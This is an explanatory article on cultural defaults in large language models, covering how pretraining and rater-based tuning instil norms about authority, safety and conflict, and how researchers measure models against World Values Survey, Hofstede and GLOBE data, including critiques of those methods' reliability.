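# Cultural bias in large language models: default norms on safety, authority and conflict

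## What is a cultural default in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice as well as facts. Advice depends on norms, which are shared expectations about what is polite, who may contradict whom and how much danger is tolerable. A model's cultural default is the set of norms its answers follow when the prompt names no culture.

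The question "How do I tell my manager that this plan is unsafe?" has more than one proper answer. One is to ask for a private word, or to let a trusted senior colleague carry the message, so that nobody loses standing. Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, heard this view in interviews with 17 health professionals in Dubai. One senior dentist explained that with someone you know well, "you do not go straight to formal channels". Another proper answer is to tell the manager now, plainly and face to face. Weiste, Stevanovic and colleagues (2024), in *You should have addressed it directly*, recorded workshops with 14 Finnish teams that care for older people, and found staff holding one another to this standard. A ward manager complained about employees who expected a manager to "read between the lines". The Finnish talk was mostly about friction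 between colleagues, so it applies a little less directly to an unsafe plan.

Views varied within both workplaces. Some Dubai interviewees called speaking up a duty of conscience or faith that overrides discomfort. Emirati nationals talked as custodians of the health system, while expatriates often described themselves as guests in it. The Finnish care workers admitted that directness was hard to practise but did not question it as an ideal. When the question comes without context, a model's answer will still lean one way or the other, and that lean is its default.

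### How training puts norms into a model

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. The model can pick up a default about how to deal with managers without anyone writing a rule. If workers who notice a hazard go straight to the boss in most of the stories, manuals and forum posts on the subject, advice to tell the boss directly becomes the more likely continuation of a user's question about a hazard. English supplies far more of this text than any other language, so the habits of people who write in English have the most influence.

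After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Staff or contractors write example answers for it to imitate, and a writer who thinks good employees speak plainly will write examples that reflect that view. Raters paid by the developer then compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, and tunes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores.

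The tuning can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer the direct answer about the unsafe plan, 30 per cent prefer the discreet one, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. In the textbook version of the method, the model ends with odds of (70/30)^(1/β) in favour of the direct answer, where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the model as it was before this step. With β at 1, the odds are 7 to 3, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, they are roughly 4,800 to 1, so the model would almost never give the discreet answer.

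Developers also write principles for their models, and some replace part of the rating work with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. General principles do not settle cases like the worried employee's, where both answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Rahman and Salam (2026) point out in *CCD-Bench* that these three criteria give little guidance when two legitimate values conflict.

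It is hard to tell from a finished model which stage of training contributed most to a cultural default. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, found that all of them leaned the same way, and attributed this to imbalance in the training data. They did not vary the data to check, and similar raters or post-training methods could produce the same agreement.

### Three meanings of "cultural bias"

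Researchers use "cultural bias" for different findings, and a model can show one without the others. Arora and colleagues distinguish bias in knowledge, values and preference.

The most obvious cultural problem in a model is missing knowledge. A model may not know what people in some region eat at a wedding, or what *wasta* means in the Gulf. The word refers to personal connections through which people get things done, and outsiders often translate it as corruption. Guraya and colleagues found that it served as a respectable way to raise a concern, so a model that knew only the hostile translation would give a nurse in Dubai bad advice. Researchers can test this kind of knowledge with questions that have right answers. Two such tests are CulturalBench, with 1,227 human-written questions across 45 regions, and BLEnD, with 52,600 question-answer pairs covering 16 countries and 13 languages.

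Knowing a norm is different from using it to judge behaviour. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) distinguishes facts about a culture from the principles by which people evaluate, justify and guide behaviour. To test for bias in values, researchers compare a model's opinions or advice with survey answers from real populations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) makes this comparison across ten personal dilemmas, ten countries and seven languages, using 840 answers from GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model. On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers by 0.76 on the study's scale, and the gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43. The paper attributes this to the models reproducing a traditional stereotype of Japan that current survey answers do not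 support. The advice was also less individualist than the survey answers in dilemmas about authority at work, so a single overall figure for a model can mislead.

A model shows a cultural preference when it favours one culture's option over others that are equally good. Arora and colleagues took BLEnD's questions about daily life in particular countries and had a language model reword them to name no country. Their test has 304 questions about food, family and leisure, each with four options from different cultures, drawn from a pool of twelve. For each culture, they divided the number of times a model chose that culture's option by the number of times it was offered, then scaled the results to add up to 100 per cent. A model with no preference would give each culture one twelfth, or 8.3 per cent. Averaged over GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3n E4B, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 8B and Llama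 3.3 70B, all older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026, the shares were 18.2 per cent for the United Kingdom, 17.0 for the United States, and 3.0 each for Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria.

Rahman and Salam built a similar test with weightier questions. It has 2,182 dilemmas about work, family, education and other parts of life, each with ten one-sentence answers meant to represent ten groups of societies. OpenAI's model o3 wrote the answers, so they reflect a model's idea of each culture, though human reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in the group it represented. Rahman and Salam prefer to call the resulting pattern a "cultural trend" because they think a leaning isn't necessarily harmful.

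Each meaning implies a different idea of what an unbiased model would do. It would give the correct answer in a knowledge test and match a population in a values test, though someone has to choose which population. In the preference test of Arora and colleagues, it would choose each listed culture equally often, so Assam, a state in India, should get as large a share as all of China, and a model that chose in proportion to population would count as biased. Their test also gives a reason to distinguish knowledge from preference, since adding a one-line fact about each of the four options hardly changed the models' choices. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompts didn't specify the user's culture, so the models had no particular reason to choose differently.

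### The frameworks behind the measurements

To judge whether a model matches one population better than another, researchers need data on what each population thinks. They usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Interviewers use a standard questionnaire to ask a representative sample in each country about religion, work, family, politics, tolerance and other topics. One item lists qualities that children might learn at home, such as independence and obedience, and respondents choose the ones they find especially important. The European Values Study's *New dataset versions* describes the joint data for 2017 to 2022, which contain answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. An eighth wave started in January 2024 and was due to run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*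 page. Comparisons with the seventh wave, such as the one with Nigeria and Japan above, therefore use answers that are some years old.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these surveys into a chart of countries, the Inglehart-Welzel map. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values and reflects how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Sweden lies at the self-expression end. The United States is far more traditional than most other rich countries, so "Western" covers a wide region of the map. The two axes account for over 70 per cent of the variation between countries on ten survey indicators, but this figure excludes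 variation between people in the same country. The map's publishers describe populations moving towards the upper right as an "emancipatory moral progression", and critics have objected that this makes poorer and post-Soviet countries look inferior.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, analysed data on more than 100,000 people while working at IBM between 1967 and 1973, according to the University of North Carolina's summary, *Hofstede’s Cultural Attitudes Research*. His model now has six dimensions, two of which recur in research on language models. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of an organisation or family accept and expect that power is unequal. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, Finland scores 33 and the Arab world, which Hofstede treated as a single region, scores 80. The other dimension runs from individualism, which gives more weight to personal choice,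 to collectivism, which gives more weight to duties towards family or group. An individualist adviser asked about a job offer in a distant city would start with what the applicant wants, while a collectivist one would start with what the applicant's parents need. Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* compares people in individualist societies to atoms flying around in a gas and those in collectivist societies to atoms fixed in a crystal. It also cautions that the scores "do not really 'mean' anything" and exist for convenience.

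People in cultures with high power distance can still speak up about danger. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from 172 air accidents and found that the crew had voiced safety concerns in all but two. Power distance and colleagues' responses each explained some of the variation in how crews raised these concerns. Because every flight in the sample ended in an accident, the recordings cannot show how often speaking up prevented one. Knoll et al. (2021) compared people's motives for staying silent at work with cultural scores for their societies, and concluded that the links are "more complex than commonly assumed".

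Knoll and colleagues took those scores from GLOBE, a research programme on culture and leadership that Robert House founded in 1991 and that studied 62 societies. GLOBE's researchers sorted societies into ten clusters with similar values and practices: Anglo, Germanic Europe, Nordic Europe, Latin Europe, Eastern Europe, Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia. They proposed the clusters in advance, tested them on half of the data and confirmed them on the other half (Gupta, Hanges and Dorfman, *Cultural clusters*, 2002). The Anglo cluster, for instance, includes the United States, England and Australia, and GLOBE describes it as relatively low on power distance and on in-group collectivism, meaning loyalty to one's own family or organisation. The ten answers to each dilemma in CCD-Bench correspond to these clusters.

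Face is the public self-image that people protect in conversation and conflict. None of these surveys measures it, but it matters whenever people disagree. In Dubai, passing a warning through a senior intermediary lets a manager change course without anyone watching a junior correct them. People in direct cultures protect face too; a Finnish care worker who urged colleagues to confront a staring co-worker suggested opening with "excuse me".

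### Country averages and the meaning of "majority"

Most of these frameworks reduce a country to a point or a score, which hides differences within it. The textbook chapter *Culture and Leadership* lists French-speaking Switzerland in GLOBE's Latin Europe cluster and the rest of the country in Germanic Europe. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes Hofstede's scores, also reports a large gap in power distance within Switzerland, where German-speaking employees expect their managers to consult them and French-speaking employees expect instructions. GLOBE's Anglo cluster includes South Africa, but only its white sample.

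People who share a country and a language also differ. *Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 246 Chinese workers and found that those who accepted unequal power more readily tended to report poorer communication with their superiors, with a correlation of −0.32. This correlation could only appear because the workers' views of authority varied. The respondents were 26 years old on average, and nine in ten had a university degree.

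That last detail is typical of research on human behaviour. Psychologists call the people they study most WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. These traits do not always occur together. Educated and fairly well-off people write a large part of the online text from any country, so even text from India or Nigeria probably over-represents a minority of Indians and Nigerians.

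In a language model, "majority culture" means the culture that dominates the training text and the judgements of the raters, who may live anywhere but follow a developer's written instructions. It is not the culture of most people in the world. The United States and the United Kingdom together hold about one person in twenty, and India alone has more than three times their combined population. Most tests so far have placed models' answers near those of Western countries, so the answers resemble the majority view in the models' sources but not that of the people who might use them.

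## How is a model's cultural position measured, and how reliable are the results?

The best-known way to find a model's cultural default is to give it a survey written for people and see which country's answers are closest to its own. Tao, Viberg and colleagues used this method in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024) to place five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

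### Placing a model on the map

Tao and colleagues used the ten questions behind the map. Nine cover how happy respondents are, whether they think most people can be trusted, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how proud they are of their nationality, how justifiable they consider homosexuality and abortion, what their country should aim for, and which qualities children should learn at home. The tenth asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing (scored 1), something they wouldn't mind (2), or a bad thing (3). None of the ten questions concerns physical danger or how to settle a dispute.

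Each prompt began with the sentence "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The question came next, with an instruction to reply with a score or option without giving reasons. Tao and colleagues repeated this with ten versions of the opening sentence, replacing "average human being" with "typical person", "individual", "world citizen" and so on. They set the temperature to zero, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to get the model's most likely answer each time.

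They then converted the answers to the scale of the human data, which came from 393,536 responses to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart between 2005 and 2022. Suppose people's average answer to the authority question is 1.6, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.8. A model that answers 3 then scores (3 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 1.75 on that question. A statistical method called principal component analysis supplies two sets of weights for combining the ten scores, chosen to keep as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The two weighted sums, PC1 and PC2, become map coordinates through a fixed rescaling:

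x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular)

The two sums retain 39 per cent of the variation between individual people, compared with over 70 per cent of the variation between countries, so the map discards most of the information in a person's ten answers. Finally, Tao and colleagues averaged the model's coordinates over the ten wordings and measured the straight-line distance from this average to each of 107 countries and territories.

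The results are out of date, since the newest of the five models is from May 2024. GPT-4o lay 0.20 map units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21), and Jordan was the farthest country from both. GPT-4 was farther from its closest country, Australia (0.86). All five models, including the older GPT-3, leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the other axis varied, with no trend over time. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the procedure on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and also found a systematic skew.

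Tao and colleagues listed three possible causes: the English prompts, the training text and the values of developers in the United States. They could not separate these causes because OpenAI had published little about how it trained the later models. They also warned that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

The comparison is also weak because a country's point averages thousands of people who disagree with one another, while a model tends to give the same answer repeatedly. If 60 per cent of a country's people answer 3 and 40 per cent answer 1, the country scores 2.2, but a model that always gives the majority answer scores 3. A model could therefore agree with a country's majority on every question and still be some distance from that country on the map.

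### How much of a position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether a model's coordinates change when researchers ask the questions slightly differently. They put the same ten questions to 12 models and built their map from the 88 countries with complete data. They varied the opening sentence, using 30 in total: the ten neutral ones from Tao and colleagues, ten friendly ones ("We'd love to hear what you think") and ten they called combative ("Be frank and give your direct answer"). They also asked each question ten times in identical words with different random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices.

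For each pair of a model and a question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed is the spread of the model's answers across the ten identical repeats, σ_prompt is the spread across the 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the spread of the 12 models' average answers to that question. A pair fails if the ratio is above 1.

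On the question about respect for authority, answers from Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, varied by 0.71 across seeds and 0.57 across wordings, while the spread between models was 0.59. The ratio is (0.71 + 0.57) / 0.59, or about 2.2, so this pairing of model and question clearly fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes on the same question with (0.00 + 0.46) / 0.59 = 0.78. Its seed variation of 0.00 is partly an artefact, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, so the true ratio may be higher.

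Three of the 120 pairs had no ratio because the model would not answer. Of the other 117, 49 (42 per cent) failed. The formula is somewhat strict because it adds the sources of noise in full, which overstates the total, since independent sources partly cancel. For example, GPT-4o fails on the happiness question with a ratio of 1.19, but it would pass with about 0.84 if its two kinds of noise were combined as independent errors (the square root of the sum of their squares). Phi3-Mini fails on authority with either method.

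| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) | Questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
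| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | no position | no position | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | no position | no position | 4 of 9 |

The positions in the table come from the neutral wordings. A bigger or better model is not necessarily steadier. GPT-4o failed three times as often as the smaller GPT-4o-mini under the same procedure. Failure rates also varied by question. A third of the models failed on respect for authority, one of the steadier items, and more than half failed on abortion.

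The name σ_culture is misleading because the measure uses no data from any country. The ratio shows whether a question distinguishes between models, not between countries such as Finland and Jordan. If all 12 models answered that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, with averages between 2.8 and 3.0, the spread between models would be at most 0.1, and a little noise would make most of them fail the ratio test. All 12 would still differ clearly from a country whose people average 1.3.

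The 42 per cent figure counts against claims that one model is more Western than another, but it does not mean that 42 per cent of the evidence for a Western lean is noise. To find out whether a model is really closer to one country than to another, researchers would have to compare the noise with the differences between countries.

A pass can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, yet it passed with a ratio of 0.57 because wide disagreement between the models on that question made the denominator large.

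Changing only the tone of the opening sentence could move a model far across the map. Mistral-7B shifted by 2.41 map units when the tone changed from neutral to another, while Qwen2.5-3B shifted by at most 0.11. On the map of Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o's average distance from all 107 countries was 2.42, so Mistral-7B's shift is as large as many of the differences the map is meant to show. On average, friendly and combative tones both moved models further towards self-expression and secular values.

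Even so, all ten models with a position landed in the self-expressive half of the map under neutral wording, including four from Chinese developers. This broad result held up, but more precise placements did not. Nguyen and Ahmad put GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the reference point they took from Tao and colleagues. Differences between the two maps may explain part of that gap, but it is more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland, its nearest neighbour. The method can therefore show that GPT-4o is far from Jordan, but not that Finland is the closest country to it.

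The result is also limited because the map omits two models that declined to answer some of the questions. Llama3.1-8B declined to answer on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, which was trained for Arabic and is the only model built for the Arab world, declined on national pride. Developers often train models to avoid contested topics, and the map depends on such topics to separate countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, so they could not tell whether the shared lean comes from the models or from the language of the questions.

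Rewording a question to get around a refusal can change the measured reliability. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", the median ratio for that question was 1.45. With the survey's own wording, which asks how important God is, it fell to 0.95. They say their ratio tests reliability (whether answers are consistent), not validity (whether the questions measure culture at all). A model could pass this test on every question even if its answers had no bearing on the advice it gives.

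### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions that researchers make when they survey models. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all large models from late 2024 and early 2025.

Stability is the assumption that a model's cultural alignment is a property of the model rather than of the test's layout. Khan and colleagues took 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries and put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114. They then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the typical difference between countries. Because the 0.114 benchmark comes from human data, this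 result is more directly relevant to cultural claims than Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio.

The study also measured preferences that models show without being asked about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs with the same content but opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Asking the models for reasons before the rating shifted preferences between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, the largest effect in the study. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach shifted preferences on individualism by 0.29.

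Power distance results were fairly stable. Asking for reasons changed them by 0.015, and the only significant effect was 0.046, from changing the number of points on the rating scale. This is mildly encouraging for research on authority, though the results may have been stable because the models distinguished little between the two letters in the power distance pairs.

Extrapolability is the assumption that if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree with it on others. Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model complete Hofstede's questionnaire as a person from each country assigned to it. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then again using only some of the dimensions, and checked how well the groupings matched. The match was close to chance with one or two dimensions and became strong only with most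 of the six.

Real survey answers from the same countries showed much the same pattern, so the problem is not limited to language models. The test is indirect, since some match is inevitable as the partial set approaches the full one. Still, it is good reason not to infer a model's norms on danger or mediation from its place on a map with one question about authority.

Steerability is the assumption that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given culture. Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. They used one prompt adapted from earlier research and one that software had tuned on half of the questions and the matching human answers. They divided the average distance between models and humans by the average distance between countries. This ratio was 6.14 for the adapted prompt and 1.94 for the tuned one. Even with the tuned prompt,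 another country's answers were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than the answers of a model told to imitate it.

Part of that gap probably arises because a country's answers are averages, while a model picks one option at a time. Tao and colleagues had more favourable results, with most GPT answers moving closer to a country's position on their map when that country was named. But they tested whether the answers improved, while Khan and colleagues tested whether the answers fell within the range of human opinion.

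Khan and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind such tests may hold in particular cases. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to disprove the result.

### Are survey averages the right target?

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject the assumption behind all these measurements that cultural alignment means matching a country's survey answers. In their view, a group's culture is whatever the group itself regards as its own, which often has nothing to do with the class or education categories that surveys use. For instance, Portuguese people of every level of education love fado music. Branco, Silva and colleagues also object that the survey approach implies a model can fit at most one culture.

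The fado example applies mainly to studies that match models to survey answers by class and education. It applies less to comparisons of national views on authority, because a disagreement about obedience is still about a norm even if it stems from class or schooling. The objection about a single culture is sound for a model's default position, since one position cannot be close to both Finland's and Jordan's, but it does not apply when researchers ask the model to answer for each country in turn.

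As an alternative, Branco and colleagues had nine Portuguese students write questions as they would come up in casual conversation, without naming the country. One asks in what year "the republican revolution" took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 per cent of the 327 questions correctly, and 78 per cent when instructed to assume a Portuguese context. Across the seven models tested, the instruction raised scores by 20 to 42 points. Unlike a survey, this design shows which country a model assumes when none is named. But each question needs one factual answer that everyone who grew up in Portugal would know. Questions about norms, such as "Should I correct my boss in front of others?", have no such answer, so researchers still need surveys or human judges for them.

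### Questionnaires, forced choices and free advice

Questionnaires cost little to run, and they come with human answers from many countries for comparison. The typical error in using them is to treat a model's answer about values as a sign of what it would do. A model may answer that greater respect for authority would be bad and still advise a worried employee to keep quiet. A one-digit answer also leaves out conditions and reasons, and both groups of researchers found that it can change with the wording.

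Forced choices between valid options come closer to a decision. In Rahman and Salam's dilemmas, the ten answers carry no cultural labels, and each appears equally often in every position on the list, so a habit of picking the first answer cannot be mistaken for a cultural preference. The typical error of this design is to produce an apparent preference where the model has little or none.

A model's measured preferences can depend on the answer options it is given. Khan and colleagues showed this by revisiting an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They had the model compare 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

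A model may have learned to pick the neutral option whenever a question looks sensitive, and someone who asks for advice usually needs a recommendation. Forcing a choice removes that option and can show which way the model leans, but not how strongly. A model may also choose an answer because it is better written or more practical than the other nine, rather than for the culture it reflects.

Asking for open-ended advice is the most realistic test, because the model answers in its own words, as it would for a user. The typical error arises in scoring, when the advice has to be converted into a number. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, to score the advice for individualism, with no human raters to check them. Their scores correlated at 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation. The scoring instructions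 also included the user's country, which may have led the models to score the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German.

The survey half of that comparison also appears to be faulty. The audit uses Q71 to measure attitudes to authority, but in the survey's seventh wave that item asks about confidence in the government. It uses Q45 for divorce, but that item asks about greater respect for authority. If the audit did use the wrong items, the gaps it reports between advice and local values, including those for Nigeria and Japan, are not reliable.

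### When a language model does the scoring

LLM judges can score thousands of answers, but they tend to miss errors that a local reader would notice. *JuICE* (2026) had 44 native speakers mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesians associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. The judges, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, caught at most 48 per cent of the errors that the native speakers had marked. The best judge overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51 on a measure that combines errors caught with false alarms avoided, where 1 is perfect. The judges did better on plain factual mistakes than on wrong connotations or missing context, which are the likely errors in advice on how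 to contradict a senior colleague.

A language model used as a judge may also work well for one culture and badly for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated AI-generated stories about their own cultures, and five language models rated the same stories. For the Luo community, the models' scores correlated closely with the human ratings (0.82 to 0.89). For the AmaXhosa, no model's scores showed a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings. For Xichangana, the models rated the stories as fairly good, with scores of 60 to 69, while the community's representatives gave them an average of 24.5.

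Other evidence on LLM judges is more favourable. In *CURE* (2025), three trained annotators and an LLM judge scored 400 answers with the same detailed scoring guide, and their ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.81. They still disagreed strongly on about one answer in five, often because the judge had missed a conflict between norms or a distinction within a culture. Explicit criteria seem to help, as the judges in *JuICE* also caught more of the subtle errors when they had a list of error types with examples. But a correlation over all 400 answers can hide the judge's poor performance on a particular culture, such as the AmaXhosa.

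A model's measured agreement with people also depends on which people are asked. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings from five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures. Raters within each group largely agreed, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12). Convenience-store food, for example, suggests poor quality in the United States and fresh, dependable meals in China.

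Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, then rated the same pictures. On a five-point scale, their ratings differed from the Americans' by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese raters happened to give higher ratings than the Americans on most of the disputed pictures. The models' general tendency to avoid low ratings therefore appeared as a cultural lean toward the Chinese raters. Telling the models to judge as Americans reduced the lean but did not remove it. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, because an average would hide the difference between them.

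## Whose norms do models follow when no culture is named, and where do they come from?

Rahman and Salam's CCD-Bench gives language models 2,182 dilemmas and makes them choose between ten answers to each, written for different cultures. All 17 models tested chose the answer written for Nordic Europe most often. They included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, along with models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. All are older than the leading models of December 2026, and Rahman and Salam left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

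### Ten answers to each dilemma

The dilemmas come from CDEval, an earlier collection of short questions meant to draw different answers from different cultures. For each dilemma, Rahman and Salam gave OpenAI's o3 the GLOBE results for the ten clusters, without the clusters' names, and had it write ten answers based on them. If two answers to a dilemma shared too much wording, o3 rewrote one. Rahman and Salam dropped 22 dilemmas whose answers stayed too similar.

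They illustrate this kind of conflict with the question "How do you perceive the sharing of responsibilities within the family?" One legitimate answer is to divide tasks by merit, so that whoever cooks best does the cooking. Another is to go by age, with the grandparents deciding and the younger members carrying out their decisions. A third is to split every chore evenly between men and women. The models had to give a reason for each choice.

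A model with no preference would choose each cluster's answer 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the average shares that Rahman and Salam report for six clusters. The last column shows how GLOBE rated these societies on future orientation, or how much people plan ahead and put off rewards.

| Cluster | Share of choices | Future orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% | high |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% | high |
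| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% | middling |
| Anglo | 11.3% | middling |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% | low |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% | low |

The other four clusters (Latin Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia) account for the remaining 33.2 per cent, an average of 8.3 per cent each.

The share of Nordic answers ranged from 16.1 per cent for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and no model chose the Eastern European or the Middle Eastern answer more than 8.2 per cent of the time. The subject of the dilemma mattered less than the model. Nordic answers were the most common in all seven areas of life, with 23.9 per cent in family dilemmas, 20.6 per cent in dilemmas about work and 15.6 per cent in those about lifestyle. The order of the answers had a negligible effect.

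### Does the Nordic answer win because it is Nordic?

Since o3 wrote all the options from a list of scores, the other models may have picked whichever option sounded wisest. The last column of the table gives some reason to suspect this. If o3 worked from GLOBE's scores for how people in each society behave, it had to write Nordic and Germanic advice for people who plan ahead, and Eastern European and Middle Eastern advice for people who plan less. Almost any adviser asked about a child's schooling or a career change would prefer the answer that includes a plan.

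The models' explanations fit this suspicion. Future orientation appeared in 35.0 per cent of them and performance orientation, the rewarding of good results, in 37.1 per cent. These two were the most common pair in explanations that gave more than one value. Gender equality appeared in only 5.7 per cent, although Nordic societies score high on it. The most common value, at 38.2 per cent, was loyalty to one's family or organisation, on which GLOBE rates Nordic societies low. A model's explanation is not a reliable account of what caused its choice, and it can mention a value without endorsing it. Still, the explanations give little sign that the models favoured distinctively Nordic values.

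Sub-Saharan Africa ranks third, just ahead of the Anglo cluster, and a Western lean doesn't easily explain this either. Rahman and Salam suggest that many models tend toward reasoning that is collectivist but not hierarchical. The ranking may also reflect tone, since developers train models to be warm. GLOBE rates the Sub-Saharan cluster high on humane orientation, meaning kindness and generosity, so o3 may have given the cluster's answers a warmer tone.

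The test also has no human baseline. People checked that each answer was reasonable for its cluster, but that is much weaker evidence than showing that people there would choose it. If Egyptians, given the same ten sentences, also picked the Nordic one a fifth of the time and the Middle Eastern one about one time in seventeen, the models would agree with Egyptians, and the shares in the table would reflect how o3 writes. Asking people in several clusters to make the same choices would settle this, as would a second set of answers by local writers.

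The Nordic result has some independent support. Tao and colleagues' map, which involves no AI-written options, also put GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo close to Nordic countries. The lean towards northern Europe is therefore probably real, but its size in CCD-Bench, twice the rate expected by chance, is probably partly due to how o3 wrote the answers.

### Which countries do models bring up?

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested what models come up with by themselves, which a choice between prepared answers does not show. They asked questions on 66 subjects, including manners, work culture, conflict resolution, and power and hierarchy. Each question leaves the place open, as in "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?", so the model has to choose one.

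The researchers asked eight models the questions in 24 languages: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next 80B. All are older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026. GPT-4o mini then listed the countries mentioned in each answer, and its lists were over 98 per cent accurate in a manual check of 264 answers in four languages.

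About two-thirds of the time, the models talked about a country where the language of the question is official. With those countries removed, Japan came first, with an average of 577 mentions per language across the eight models. The United States followed with 414, then India with 197, China with 170 and France with 153. Even in English, Japan had more mentions than the United States, 2,893 to 2,028.

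Japan's lead varies more by language than these averages suggest. Excluding English and Japanese, Japan was ahead of the United States in 11 languages and behind it in the other 11. Its largest leads were in Russian and Chinese, which have a lot of text on the web. The United States was ahead in Korean, Persian, Swahili and Hausa, among others.

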